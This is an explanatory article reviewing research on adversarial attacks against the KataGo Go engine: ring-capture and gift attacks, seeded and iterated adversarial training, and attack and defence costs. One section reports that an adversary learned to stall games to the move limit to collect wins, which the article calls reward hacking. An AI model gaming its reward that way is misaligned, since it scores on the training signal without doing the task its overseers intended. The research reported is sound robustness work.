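Pure transformers did poorly in their tests as well. On 9×9 boards, a network of six transformer blocks won 39.85% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 54.60% for six convolutional blocks. The best arrangement, two convolutional blocks and one transformer block in that order, twice, won 60.80%.

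The full-size Go experiment compared two ten-block networks, one entirely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks. To save compute, both were trained on a million games between strong human players instead of by self-play. Two tests then used 24 games in which the original cyclic adversary had built a ring against KataGo.

In one test, each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error on rings was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. If these errors are averages per point, predicting 0 everywhere, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore often confidently wrong, and the mixed one did about as well on average as always predicting 0. In the example game that Ju and colleagues show, the mixed network assigns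 the doomed stones to the right player, so it probably got some rings right and others badly wrong.

In the other test, the networks played on from those 24 positions against the adversary, 30 games from each. The adversary's attack succeeded in 70.44% of games against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed network, with a statistical uncertainty of about three percentage points on each figure. The mixed network also did better on ladders, another pattern that depends on distant stones. It predicted with 80.01% accuracy whether the chased stones would escape, compared with 59.15% for the convolutional network.

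Attention seems to help, but the adversary had trained against KataGo and had no chance to adapt to the mixed network. ViT-victim lost only 2.5% of games to the same unadapted adversary and 78% after fine-tuning, at far higher search, so a low loss rate against an old attack is weak evidence of how a network will do against a new one. Unlike the ViT-victim test, Ju and colleagues' test started from positions that already contained a ring, which makes the adversary's job easier and the 23.91% loss rate higher than it would be over whole games. Still, the mixed network lost those games to an opponent that a novice can beat, in positions where the defence is often simple.

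### KataGo's own transformer networks

KataGo has since moved towards transformers. Its release of 25 May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, was mostly maintenance. By early August, the Go analysis service AI Sensei had switched its servers to a new transformer-based KataGo network. In *Transformers are here*, the company reports significantly stronger analysis at essentially the same speed, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights".

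This differs from the earlier experiments, in which pure transformers were weaker than convolutional networks for the same compute. Better design and much more training data could explain the difference. The remark about complicated fights comes from a company that sells the analysis, and it concerns ordinary games. KataGo's networks improved at ordinary fights for years without learning to judge rings, so the remark is no reason to think that the new networks can judge them.

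Given the results for ViT-victim, an adversary could probably learn to beat a KataGo transformer too, at least if the network had no special training on rings. The new networks have probably learned from KataGo's current games, a small share of which start from positions taken from known attacks. If they lost less often to the old adversaries, the cause could therefore be the transformer or the training data. To find out which, someone would have to train new adversaries against a transformer and a convolutional network that were trained on the same games.

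### Self-play, depth and rare positions

With convolution ruled out as the main cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which both players are the same network and share the same errors. If a ring appears in a self-play game and both copies wrongly rate it as safe, the copy that could capture it is unlikely to try. The ring survives, its owner wins, and the value output learns that rings like this one are safe. An opponent that rated the ring differently would try the capture, and the game would then provide evidence that the ring was vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest training against a varied population of opponents as a possible remedy, though they did not try it.

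The experiment with human games complicates this explanation. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network was trained without self-play, yet the original attack beat it in 70.44% of games started from ring positions. Its training games came from people, who judge a ring as they would any other group. But strong players seldom build a ring that is about to die or let an opponent build one, so their games contain few examples of rings being captured. Wu likewise says it is hard to find enough natural examples in professional games to train on. The network was small and the test used positions prepared by the adversary, so this is only one piece of evidence. It suggests, though, that training on either self-play or human games can leave a network with too few informative rings.

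Another possible explanation is that sixteen layers are too few to trace a large group all the way round the board. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would manage it. If depth were the problem, smaller boards should help, because their rings are shorter. But Tseng and colleagues found that ViT-victim was still very vulnerable to its adversary on 13 by 13 boards, about the size at which base-victim also starts to lose, and that it misjudged the hand-made ring at 11 by 11.

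The 16-layer network also had room to learn more. The team trained another network of the same size on games from KataGo's stronger networks, and it was an estimated 277 Elo points stronger than ViT-victim at 300 visits. But spare capacity for ordinary play does not imply an ability to trace rings. Base-victim's 40 blocks are also a reason to doubt that a modest increase in depth would help. In the toy example, extra layers even make matters worse because they allow more laps, but this may not happen in a real network.

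Tseng and colleagues leave open the much broader possibility that the cause lies in deep learning in general. Networks tend to learn whatever rule most easily fits their training examples, and such a rule can fail on cases that the examples hardly cover. This explanation is hard to test because every engine in the comparison is a deep network. It is largely compatible with the other explanations, since Wu's shortcut would be an example of such a rule, and the shortage of rings in the training games would explain why the shortcut survived.

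Looking inside a network would test Wu's account more directly than playing matches. Ju and colleagues began to do this by mapping which points of the board the transformer blocks attend to. In a game with a ring, one map concentrates on the white stones that stay alive until the end, which are scattered over the whole board. This shows that the mixed network has access to some information about life and death across long distances. But they picked a few maps out of many, and an attention map does not show how the network uses the information, so it cannot confirm or refute double counting.

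The method from their ladder experiment might work better here. They froze the trained network and trained a small extra output to predict from its internal values whether a ladder works. Someone could train a similar output to predict a group's number of liberties, using only groups without loops, and then apply it to rings. If Wu is right, the prediction should be too high on a closed ring and return to the true value when one stone breaks the ring. If the prediction were correct and the network still rated the ring as safe, the error would have to be in a later step.

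So far, a shortage of useful training examples explains more of the results than any particular network design does. It fits the results for the convolutional engines, the transformer and the networks trained on human games, as well as the 11 by 11 test, where the ring alone makes the difference. It also implies that the error should shrink if training includes enough rings, which Wu began to test soon after the attack appeared. It is unclear how many would be enough, because rings vary in size, in the shape and liberties of the group inside, and in the fights around them. A network could learn to judge the rings in its training games correctly without learning a rule that works for others.

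## Training on known attack positions

In December 2022, David Wu changed KataGo's training so that some self-play games started from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The rest of each game was ordinary self-play. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. At first, 0.08% of games started this way, from hand-written positions modelled on the original adversary's strategy. Wu later added other rings that online players had found KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

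The adversary made this practical because its games are an easy source of many semi-random examples. In the post that luigi quotes, Wu called the seeding a very early experiment.

Few of the self-play games were seeded. KataGo's training site lists 95.3 million self-play games and 4.74 billion rows of training data, or about 50 rows per game. At that ratio, the row counts given by Tseng and colleagues correspond to about 5.4 million games between the last unseeded network and the May 2023 network. About 4,300 of those games were seeded if the share was 0.08%, and about 16,000 if it was 0.3%. By May 2024, the same calculation gives between 20,000 and 76,000 seeded games out of 25 million.

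### Why a few games can correct the error

Ordinary self-play seldom corrects the error, because rings under attack are rare and neither copy of the engine tries to capture them. Wu says in a comment on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that even in top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

Seeding puts a ring on the board, so search can discover that the ring is in danger if the capture is close enough. For example, a ring might be three moves from capture while the network gives its owner a 95% chance of winning. KataGo's full searches in self-play used 1,500 visits per move at first and 2,000 from March 2023, which should usually be enough to find a three-move capture. If search finds it, the opposing copy of the network captures the ring and wins, and the value output is trained to predict a loss for the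 ring's owner.

In later games, a search that begins ten moves before the capture reaches positions like this one and gets a realistic value for them. The search can therefore find the attack earlier, and the network learns from that game too. In principle, the correction reaches earlier and earlier positions in the fight until the network recognises the danger with plenty of time to respond.

About two months into the seeding, Wu reported that the policy and value outputs had shifted dramatically on many ring positions. The predictions were still improving with each new network, although some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn than others.

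It was unclear how much protection this training would give. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a forum thread from about the time the seeding began, one contributor asked whether Go engines would have the same problem as image classifiers, which can be trained to resist specific alterations to images but remain vulnerable to slightly different ones. The contributor hoped that Go would be easier because every attack so far had fallen into a category that people could name, so KataGo might learn the categories one by one. The network would only have to be roughly right about each, and search would correct the remaining errors. Testing this would require an adversary trained against the seeded network.

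### May 2023: the ring moves

By May 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for five months. The original adversary had won every game against base-victim at 1 visit. It won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9%) against may23-victim, also at 1 visit, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website.

Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training with may23-victim as its opponent. After another 168 million training steps, which took 1,155 GPU-days, the new may23-adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) with the victim at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but the ring was now in the middle of one side of the board instead of the corner. The seeded positions were modelled on the original attack, so they may have contained few rings there.

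The original adversary had won 97% of its games against base-victim at 4,096 visits, so the seeded network was harder to beat, even for an opponent trained against it. However, the two adversaries received different amounts of training against their victims, so the size of the difference means little.

### December 2023: a narrower attack

The December 2023 network, dec23-victim, had received a year of seeding, about 3.3 times as much as may23-victim when measured by training data. It also used a newer convolutional design.

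Tseng and colleagues attacked dec23-victim with two adversaries. They built the first, continuous-adversary, by training may23-adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days. Its first training opponent was a KataGo network released in August 2023, playing at 1 visit. Over several months they replaced this opponent with newer releases and raised the visits, mostly to no more than 512. The last release they used came out on 11 December, shortly before dec23-victim, so the adversary never trained against dec23-victim. It still won 65% of games against dec23-victim at 4,096 visits.

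The adversary's attack is still cyclic, but much less varied than the original. The group inside the ring has nearly the same shape in every game. In one game the team describes, the adversary outlines this group by about move 65, and the victim loosely encloses it by about move 98. The adversary completes the inside shape on move 122 and then surrounds the ring. The victim has its last chance to escape on move 210 and loses the ring on move 217.

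Tseng and colleagues suspect that the seeding reduced the number of positions that dec23-victim misjudges, which would leave an adversary a narrower range of positions to exploit. The consistent shape fits this explanation. However, training puts little pressure on an adversary to vary its play once it has found a strategy that works, so the shape could partly be an accident of one training run.

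### The gift attack

The second adversary, gift-adversary, started from base-adv-early, a snapshot of the original adversary from before it had settled on attacks using ring-shaped groups. Tseng and colleagues chose this snapshot to encourage exploration, and it led to a different kind of attack. After 1,697 GPU-days of further training, gift-adversary won 91% of games against dec23-victim at 512 visits.

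The attack uses a shape that Go players call sending two, returning one. A simplified version has three points in a row. White, the victim, has a single stone on the middle point, and the left and right points are empty. A dead black group surrounds the left and middle points, and White's stones surround the right one. The black group has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live, but the white stone on the middle point prevents it from making an eye there.

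1. White plays on the left point for no good reason. White now has two connected stones, and their only liberty is the right point.
2. Black plays on the right point and captures both stones. The new black stone has only one liberty, the middle point.
3. White wants to play on the middle point and capture that stone. This would leave a white stone in the middle and the other two points empty, exactly as before step 1. The superko rule forbids this.
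4. White has to play elsewhere, and Black fills the middle point. The left point is now an eye, so the black group has two eyes and lives.

White could have kept the black group dead by playing on the right point in step 1, connecting the middle stone to the white stones outside. The gift would be pointless even without superko, because White's recapture would return the board to its starting position with Black to move, as if White had passed.

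White can get around the superko rule by making an urgent threat elsewhere. Once Black answers it, the board is different and White may recapture. The attack therefore works best when the victim has few such threats. A revived group also usually gains fewer points than a captured ring, so the adversary can't be too far behind. *Positional adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, includes ten randomly sampled games. Gift-adversary won nine of them, by 10.5 to 105.5 points, and only one of these margins exceeded 60 points.

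The closest of these games shows how slowly the trap can develop. KataGo, playing White, gave itself a 98% chance of winning by move 24. On move 206 it first offered two stones, which was harmless because the black group had no other eye yet, and it kept making such offers. On move 263 the adversary formed an eye at the top of the board, so another such offer would now save the whole group by giving it a second eye. KataGo made that offer on move 344. The adversary captured the two stones, KataGo could not recapture, and the group had two eyes by move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side on move 366, and that decided the game.

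In the gift attack, which involves no ring, the victim revives a group belonging to the adversary, whereas in a cyclic attack it overrates the safety of its own group and loses it. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the 2024 paper, Wu called the gift a straightforward blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and the value. The fatal mistake in a cyclic attack can come long before the capture. The gift's consequences come sooner, which makes it easier for search to detect, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits.

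Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises, because the exact superko rule matters in a tiny fraction of positions and shapes like this one occur fairly often in normal games where the gift is harmless. For example, if White had played the left stone before the middle one, recapturing would create a new position and be legal. The network has to distinguish boards that look the same but were reached by different move orders.

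The input that marks moves forbidden by superko doesn't help here, because White's recapture becomes illegal only after Black has captured. When the engine is choosing whether to offer the stones, the network has to predict that the recapture will be illegal, or the search has to find it.

The adversary is very specialised. It won no games against base-victim or ViT-victim, even when they had only 4 visits. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge these positions, so the adversary's failure doesn't show that other networks understand the shape. It had probably learned to steer dec23-victim in particular into such positions.

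### How the gift run learned to stall

Gift-adversary made little progress in training when the researchers raised the victim directly from 4 to 8 visits, so they added the steps in between. Its win rate later collapsed when they raised the victim from 128 to 256 visits too early, and recovered after they reversed the change.

Another problem involved the move limit in KataGo's training program, which stops a game that runs too long and awards the win according to the stones then on the board. Early in the run, the researchers had lowered this limit from 1,600 to 900 moves on a full-size board to save compute. After 475 GPU-days, they noticed that the adversary was dragging out many games to the limit with long ko fights.

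This slowed training and could also reward the adversary for stalling. An adversary that was ahead on the unfinished board, but would lose if the game continued, could stall and collect wins without learning to beat the victim. Machine learning researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal without doing the task the signal is supposed to measure.

After 632 GPU-days, the researchers began to count every game that reached the limit as a loss for the adversary, with a utility of −1. Utility is the number the adversary is trained to maximise, and it depends on the margin as well as the result. The share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. Stalling probably persisted because the worst normal defeat, in which the opponent controls the whole board, has a utility of −1.35, so an adversary that was losing badly still did better by stalling. After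 836 GPU-days, the researchers lowered the utility of stalled games to −1.6, worse than any normal defeat, and the share fell to 0%.

### February 2024: the fix and the bigger ring

After the researchers disclosed both attacks, Wu added positions from them to those used to seed training games in February 2024. By May, the fix had worked against both adversaries. At 4,096 visits, continuous-adversary's win rate fell from 65% against dec23-victim to 3% against may24-victim. At 512 visits, gift-adversary's win rate fell from 91% to 0% (0 of 200 games), so its true win rate against may24-victim is unlikely to be above about 2%.

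KataGo took several hundred million training steps to learn to beat the original adversary, but it learned to beat continuous-adversary faster. This may be because continuous-adversary builds almost the same shape every time, so a few examples cover most of what it does. KataGo had also learned something about rings by then.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, big-adversary, against may24-victim, starting from may23-adversary. They began with the victim at 16 visits and doubled the visits as the adversary improved. They stopped training once the victim reached 1,024 visits because games at that level use a lot of compute, although the adversary's win rate was still rising. Big-adversary won 75% of games against may24-victim at 4,096 visits.

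Big-adversary is named for its ring, which is larger and more oblong than the original. In a sample game, the adversary starts with a wide outline open towards the centre, and by move 63 it has filled out the group that will end up inside the ring. It then plays around the area and on the other side of the board before it starts surrounding the victim's stones in earnest around move 129. The victim completes the ring on move 198, after which it can no longer save the ring, and the adversary captures it on move 233. Big-adversary also beats older KataGo networks of the same design, so the weakness did not arise from the February update.

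Wu's comment on *Beyond the Board* helps explain why another kind of ring was available. He lists features that change how a fight around a ring should go:

- The ring may have no eye, a small one or a big one.
- The group inside may be dead, unsettled or alive.
- The stones may be solidly or loosely connected.
- The ring may be racing an outside group for liberties, trying to make eyes, or both.

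These features allow 54 combinations, before counting the size of the ring, the liberties of each group or any ko fights. In his view, ordinary self-play explores normal group fights reasonably well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over well enough to rings. An adversary will find one or two of the weak cases, more or less arbitrarily, and keep exploiting them without discovering the others.

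If this account is right, seeding training with one adversary's positions will stop that adversary but leave the network vulnerable to attacks that use other rings, as happened here. We could also infer little from the shape an adversary uses about which rings the network judges correctly.

### What the attacks cost

Tseng and colleagues report the compute used for each attack as a percentage of the compute used to train the victim. For big-adversary they give 9%, based on 3,671 GPU-days for the adversary and 41,511 for may24-victim. But 3,378 of the adversary's GPU-days went into its starting point, may23-adversary. The new training against may24-victim took only 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the victim's compute.

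| Adversary | Victim | Win rate | New training, share of victim's compute | Total with starting point, share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| may23-adversary | may23-victim | 47% at 4,096 visits | 4.5% | 13% |
| continuous-adversary | dec23-victim | 65% at 4,096 visits | 3.3% | 13% |
| gift-adversary | dec23-victim | 91% at 512 visits | 5.1% | 6% |
| big-adversary | may24-victim | 75% at 4,096 visits | 0.7% | 9% |

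Which attack needed the least training depends on whether earlier training is counted. Gift-adversary has the lowest total because it started from an early snapshot, but it needed the most new training. Big-adversary needed by far the least new training, but its total includes the training of two earlier adversaries.

The lower figure applies to an attacker who already has may23-adversary and wants to beat the next KataGo network. The total is closer to the compute an attacker would need to repeat the whole sequence from random weights. Adding the totals for continuous-adversary and big-adversary gives 8,147 GPU-days, but together they took 4,769 because they share the same starting point.

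Tseng and colleagues think continuous-adversary learned slowly because it trained against a long series of opponents and happened on a narrow attack that was hard to improve, not because dec23-victim was harder to exploit. The fall from 1,098 to 293 GPU-days of new training therefore does not show that KataGo became easier to attack.

The victim's compute is also an awkward yardstick, because most of it went into learning ordinary Go and it grows as KataGo keeps training. An attack that uses a fixed amount of compute therefore becomes a smaller percentage over time, even if the network is no easier to beat. Tseng and colleagues' figure for may24-victim also seems to be wrong. Their formula reproduces their figures for the other KataGo networks, but for this one it gives about 38,300 GPU-days rather than 41,511. With the lower number, big-adversary's new training is 0.8% of the victim's compute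 and its total is 9.6%, so the correction matters much less than whether to count the starting point.

Counting only the seeded games, Wu's defence used much less compute than the new attack. By the paper's estimates, KataGo used about 18,400 GPU-days between the last unseeded network and may24-victim. If between 0.08% and 0.3% of this went into seeded games, they took roughly 15 to 55 GPU-days. Big-adversary's new training alone took at least five times as much. But the defence also relied on someone finding the attacks first, and the researchers did most of that work.

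### KataGo since May 2024

In June 2024, may24-victim was the strongest KataGo network of its design. KataGo's developers had released the first network of a larger 28-block design on 2 May, but Tseng and colleagues did not test it because they would have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their own modified program. Big-adversary appears to be the last published adversary trained against an official KataGo network.

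KataGo's developers have continued to train on known weaknesses since then, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* (2025). It says that a privately fine-tuned network, publicly released in April 2025, may fall behind the official networks on "certain blind spot or particular misevaluation fixes" because such training was continuing through 2025. It does not name the blind spots, so they may or may not include rings.

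The public update log on KataGo's training site is no more specific. Its entries run to April 2026, when volunteers began generating self-play games with a large new 40-block network trained by outside contributors. There are no entries about cyclic groups, but this is weak evidence that work on them stopped, since the seeding of December 2022 and the additions of February 2024 are not in the log either.

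The newest networks on the site have trained on about 5.9 billion rows of data, compared with 4.3 billion for may24-victim. The increase is larger than all the data that KataGo generated between the start of the seeding and May 2024. If the share of seeded games stayed about the same, these networks have trained on more than twice as many as may24-victim had. They would probably beat the old adversaries, as may24-victim did. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a newly trained adversary could still beat them.

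## Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could seed KataGo's training with an attack only after someone had found it. Tseng and colleagues also automated the search for attacks. In iterated adversarial training, they train the engine against the latest adversary, then train the adversary against the improved engine, and repeat. If the engine has a limited number of exploitable weaknesses, enough rounds should remove them, and new adversaries should eventually fail.

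The team ran nine rounds, and the ninth adversary, a9, still won 59% of its games against the ninth victim, v9, at 4,096 visits.

The procedure also devotes a larger share of training games to the attack than KataGo's own training does. KataGo's developers mainly want strong ordinary play, so they start a few tenths of a percent of games from attack positions. Tseng and colleagues were willing to give up some ordinary strength and had the engine play 18% of its training games against the adversary. Because these were whole games rather than games from prepared positions, each one taught the engine less about the attack, but nobody had to understand the attack or write positions by hand.

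### The procedure

The first victim, v0, is base-victim, and the first adversary, a0, is Wang and colleagues' original cyclic adversary. Round $n$ then has six steps:

1. Copy the previous victim, $v_{n-1}$, along with its past training games.
2. Generate new games. In 82% of them the victim plays itself, and in 18% it plays a frozen copy of the latest adversary, $a_{n-1}$. The victim searches 300 visits per move and the adversary 600.
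3. Train the victim on these games until its win rate against $a_{n-1}$ levels off.
4. Choose one of the saved copies as $v_n$. The researchers looked for the highest win rate against $a_{n-1}$, preferred copies whose neighbours in training also did well, and broke ties in favour of the earlier copy.
5. Freeze $v_n$ and train a copy of $a_{n-1}$ against it by victim-play. The adversary searches 600 visits per move. The victim's visits start low and usually double when the adversary wins 75% of its games.
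6. Stop when the adversary wins often at a chosen number of victim visits, or when the round has used its allowance of compute. The latest copy becomes $a_n$.

The 18% share came from a preliminary experiment. The researchers fine-tuned base-victim on ten different mixtures of self-play data and data from games against the original adversary. With 80% self-play data or less, the network often became much worse against a frozen copy of base-victim. With 95% or more, it learned to beat the adversary more slowly. They settled on 90%. The victim learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so a self-play game produces twice as much data for the policy. Playing 82% of games as self-play therefore gives about 90% self-play data.

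They also cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, to a tenth of KataGo's default. The default rate made the engine much weaker at the start of fine-tuning.

The victim's 300 visits use about as much compute as the adversary's 600, because roughly half of the adversary's search steps run the victim's network and the rest run the adversary's own, far smaller network.

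In the first four rounds, the adversary's curriculum began with partly trained copies of the new victim. The researchers then noticed that every finished victim was vulnerable at 1 visit, so from round 5 they started the curriculum with the finished victim at 4 visits.

### What the victims learned

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. With 16 visits or more, a victim could typically beat all the earlier adversaries too, although at 16 visits it still lost a significant share of games. At 4 visits, the victims remained vulnerable throughout.

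The researchers set the victim's window of training games to 68 million rows of data, to match base-victim's. This was large enough to hold every game from every earlier round, so a victim in round 7 was still learning from games against the adversaries of rounds 1 to 5. The researchers had not planned this, but they think it probably helped.

Adversary training used far more steps per round and a smaller window, so the previous round's games had all left the window within 132 million steps. The new adversaries still beat the old victims. This suggests that an attack that beats the newest victim usually works on earlier ones without further training against them.

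The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate. In round 1 the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers continued to 61 GPU-days to try to eliminate the last losses, but failed. Even an occasional loss at 256 visits is notable because these adversaries, unlike strong opponents, play badly once their trick fails.

### How the attacks changed

All nine adversaries won by capturing a ring. The table lists what each round used and how the attack changed, based on the game reviews and board maps of Tseng and colleagues. The fourth column gives the highest number of visits the victim had while the adversary trained against it.

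| Round | Victim training (GPU-days) | Adversary training (GPU-days) | Victim's highest visits | The new adversary's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | very large inside group, larger ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | smaller ring, nearer the centre, less regular |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | small inside group that begins at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
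| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | as in round 4, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | as in round 4 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | inside group with ko fights, most often two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | inside group with ko fights, most often one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | small diamond inside a slightly smaller ring |

The original attack leaves a weak group inside the victim's ring, so the victim can save the ring by capturing that group. In the attack used by the first adversary, a1, the inside group is alive, so the victim cannot capture it. The victim has to make a second eye for the ring, connect it to other stones or break through the stones around it. Learning only to capture the inside group in time would not prepare an engine for this attack.

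The adversaries of rounds 4 to 6 first marked out their own territory, with the future inside group on its edge. The victim then invaded and cut that group off from the rest, closing the ring. In most ring attacks, the adversary instead places the inside group early and lets the victim take territory around it.

In round 9 the adversary at first settled on an inside group with two kos and almost the same shape in every game. It later dropped the kos and began to build a diamond of four stones around one empty point. The victim tends to surround the diamond with a square, which is close to the smallest ring possible.

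*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the team's website, describes one such game, in which v9 used 65,536 visits per move. The adversary finished its diamond in the centre on move 39, and the victim had closed a ring around it by move 80. The adversary then let the ring grow while gradually surrounding it, and completed the encirclement on move 193. By then the ring was lost, but the adversary did not capture it until move 231.

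These variants are all the same trick to a human player, and Tseng and colleagues think that someone who knows how to beat one would almost certainly beat them all. The victims did not generalise this way. After nine rounds of training against nine versions of the ring attack, v9 still misjudged a tenth, whose inside group was simpler than in most of the others.

### Rounds that stalled

The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims when the victims used 16 or more visits. Rounds 6 and 8 were among the shorter attack rounds, because by then the researchers no longer expected to reach high visits and had set a budget of about 250 million training steps per round. Short training explains round 5 less well, since that round used 862 GPU-days and its victim still never got beyond 32 visits.

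The victims in rounds 5, 6 and 8 seemed hard to attack, but they had weaknesses that the adversaries in those rounds had not found. The later adversary a9 reached 512 visits with 1,005 GPU-days, and it also beats every earlier victim at 4,096 visits, including those three. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries got stuck refining the first approach that worked a little. They allow that the victims might have become more robust in another sense, by needing more training time before an attack emerges. One run per round isn't enough to distinguish this from bad luck.

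The stalled rounds also weakened the defence. A victim learns most from games in which the adversary exposes an error, and a weak adversary seldom does. In round 9, the victim trained against a8, one of the stalled adversaries. Its win rate in training stayed around 97%, so only about one game in 200 was a loss to the adversary. Training did improve the victim when it searched very little, raising its win rate at 8 visits from 49% to 74%. But v9 had less to learn from than nine full rounds of strong attacks would have provided, which makes it a weaker test of the method. Tseng and colleagues doubt that defence rounds against weak adversaries provide a useful training signal.

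The run ended after round 9 because the researchers had used up their compute budget, not because the method had converged. They trained a9 to test v9 but did not train a victim against a9.

### Two attacks from outside the sequence

An adversary trained alongside the victims may not represent what an outside attacker would find. The researchers therefore trained two validation adversaries solely to test v9, without access to v1 to v8 or to the adversaries from the nine rounds. The first, atari-adversary, started from base-adv-early, a snapshot of the original adversary from before it settled on rings, and the second, stall-adversary, started from the finished original adversary.

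| Adversary | Win rate against v9 at 512 visits | Win rate against v9 at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| atari-adversary | 81% | 4% |
| stall-adversary | 91% | 5% |
| a9 | (not part of this comparison) | 59% |

At 512 visits v9 is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, but both attacks beat it easily. The adversaries don't seem to win by looking further ahead, although they search 600 visits in these games, slightly more than the victim. Stall-adversary did as well at 64 visits as at 600, and atari-adversary won 13% of games without any search.

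Atari-adversary also learned quickly to beat v9 at low visits, winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, including the training of its starting snapshot. The original adversary took longer to learn to exploit the unhardened base-victim. Atari-adversary's progress at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute as at 256, and had levelled off by 1,401 GPU-days.

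### The bamboo joint

The atari-adversary is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, where the victim could capture them at any moment. Its main trick uses a bamboo joint, a common and usually strong shape in which two adjacent white stones sit directly opposite another two, with two empty points between the pairs. If Black plays on one of the empty points, White connects the pairs by playing on the other, so White normally doesn't need to worry about the link.

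The link is safe, but making it uses up a liberty. In a simplified example, Black has almost completely surrounded a large white ring. The ring includes one bamboo joint, and its only remaining liberties are the two points in the joint's gap and one point elsewhere.

1. Black plays on one of the two gap points and threatens to cut the joint. White's ring has two liberties left.
2. White connects on the other gap point, as any player would in a normal position. The ring now has one liberty, the point elsewhere.
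3. Black plays there and captures the whole ring.

In step 2, White should have captured one of the black stones in atari next to the ring, which would have given the ring a new liberty. Connecting wasn't necessary to hold the ring together, because a ring cut in one place is still connected the other way round.

The game on *Iterated adversarial training* follows this pattern on a larger scale. The victim made its first bamboo joint on move 24 and others on moves 28 and 52. By move 102 its stones formed a large ring. The adversary closed in over more than a hundred moves and began to threaten the joints on move 217. The victim connected on moves 218 and 220, losing liberties each time. It made the fatal mistake on move 222, and the adversary captured everything on move 223.

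This is close to the trap that the early snapshot set for KataGo. Further training against v9 made the trap more elaborate and added a ring, but the fine-tuned adversary seems to have kept its original approach. Apparently the nine rounds had not taught v9 to avoid this mistake when it searches little. All the adversaries in those rounds descended from the finished cyclic adversary, which had mostly stopped using this trick.

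Because the trick needs space, atari-adversary won with it at 512 victim visits only on boards of 15 by 15 or larger, while a9's compact ring worked on boards as small as 11 by 11.

### An opening of passes

The second validation adversary, stall-adversary, begins by passing several times. In the sample game it plays its first stone on move 9. If Black passed on the first move and White did too, the game would end on an empty board and White would win by komi. One of KataGo's default settings prevents this by making the engine conservative about passing. With the setting switched off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think that an adversary trained with the setting off would have found another ring attack.

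It is unclear what the passes achieve. KataGo's network receives only the last five moves as history, so later in the game it has no direct record of the early passes. The researchers suggest that having fewer stones on the board might make the position unfamiliar to the network, or that the passes might suit this adversary's play away from the ring. The adversary tends to build very long groups along the second line from the edge. These leave the centre to the victim, which gives the ring room to form. They also leave many small but worthwhile moves along the side, which may draw the victim's search away from the ring at the critical moment.

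The rest of the attack is conventional. Its inside group resembles the original adversary's, and its rings are mostly six by six squares. In the sample game, the inside group was complete by move 63, and the encirclement started in earnest on move 105. The victim played many moves on the left side while the adversary tightened the encirclement. On move 232, the victim could still have saved the ring by attacking a black group in the lower right corner, but it played at the top instead.

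After 211 GPU-days of fine-tuning, a close relative of the original adversary won 91% of games against v9 at 512 visits. This is a little surprising because each victim since v1 had trained on games against the original adversary, and those games were still in v9's training window.

### How much the failures at 4,096 visits mean

Only a9 beat v9 at 4,096 visits. It descended from nine adversaries, each trained against an earlier version of v9, an advantage that an outsider would lack. Neither independent attack won more than 5% of its games against v9, whereas base-victim lost 97% of its games at the same setting. Releasing v9 and keeping the rest of the sequence private might give reasonable protection, at least against attackers who use about as much compute as these two adversaries did.

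I would put limited weight on this, since it rests on two training runs.

Progress in adversary training is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. The curve for atari-adversary is consistent with either a permanent plateau or a similar jump later. Total compute may matter too, since a9 and its ancestors used at least three times as much as either validation adversary. But the final round of training alone does not explain the difference, because training a9 from a8 took 1,005 GPU-days, less than the 1,237 that atari-adversary used against v9.

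The success of a9 also shows that v9 still makes exploitable errors at 4,096 visits. The two failures suggest only that some training runs don't find these errors.

### What the attacks and defences cost

The nine defence rounds took 282 GPU-days and the nine attack rounds took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The gap was much wider in round 4, when the victim took 8 GPU-days to train and the adversary took 1,195. The victim only has to learn to counter one attack that its opponent keeps repeating, whereas the adversary has to find a new attack.

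Some of the attack compute was avoidable. In round 4 the researchers moved the adversary from a partly trained victim straight to the finished one at 64 visits, where it won 3% of games. They went back and trained for longer, but reached only 5%. Starting at 4 visits worked better, and they estimate that doing this from the beginning would have saved 420 GPU-days. The 238 GPU-days for round 1 are an estimate for an efficient set-up, but the actual run used 703. Neither correction changes the ratio much.

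The ratio makes defence look cheap, but the defender in this procedure has to pay for the attacks as well. Tseng and colleagues include them in their figure for v9:

| Part of v9's training | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| base-victim | 21,681 |
| the original adversary, a0 | 2,223 |
| adversaries a1 to a8 | 4,110 |
| victims v1 to v9 | 282 |
| Total | 28,296 |

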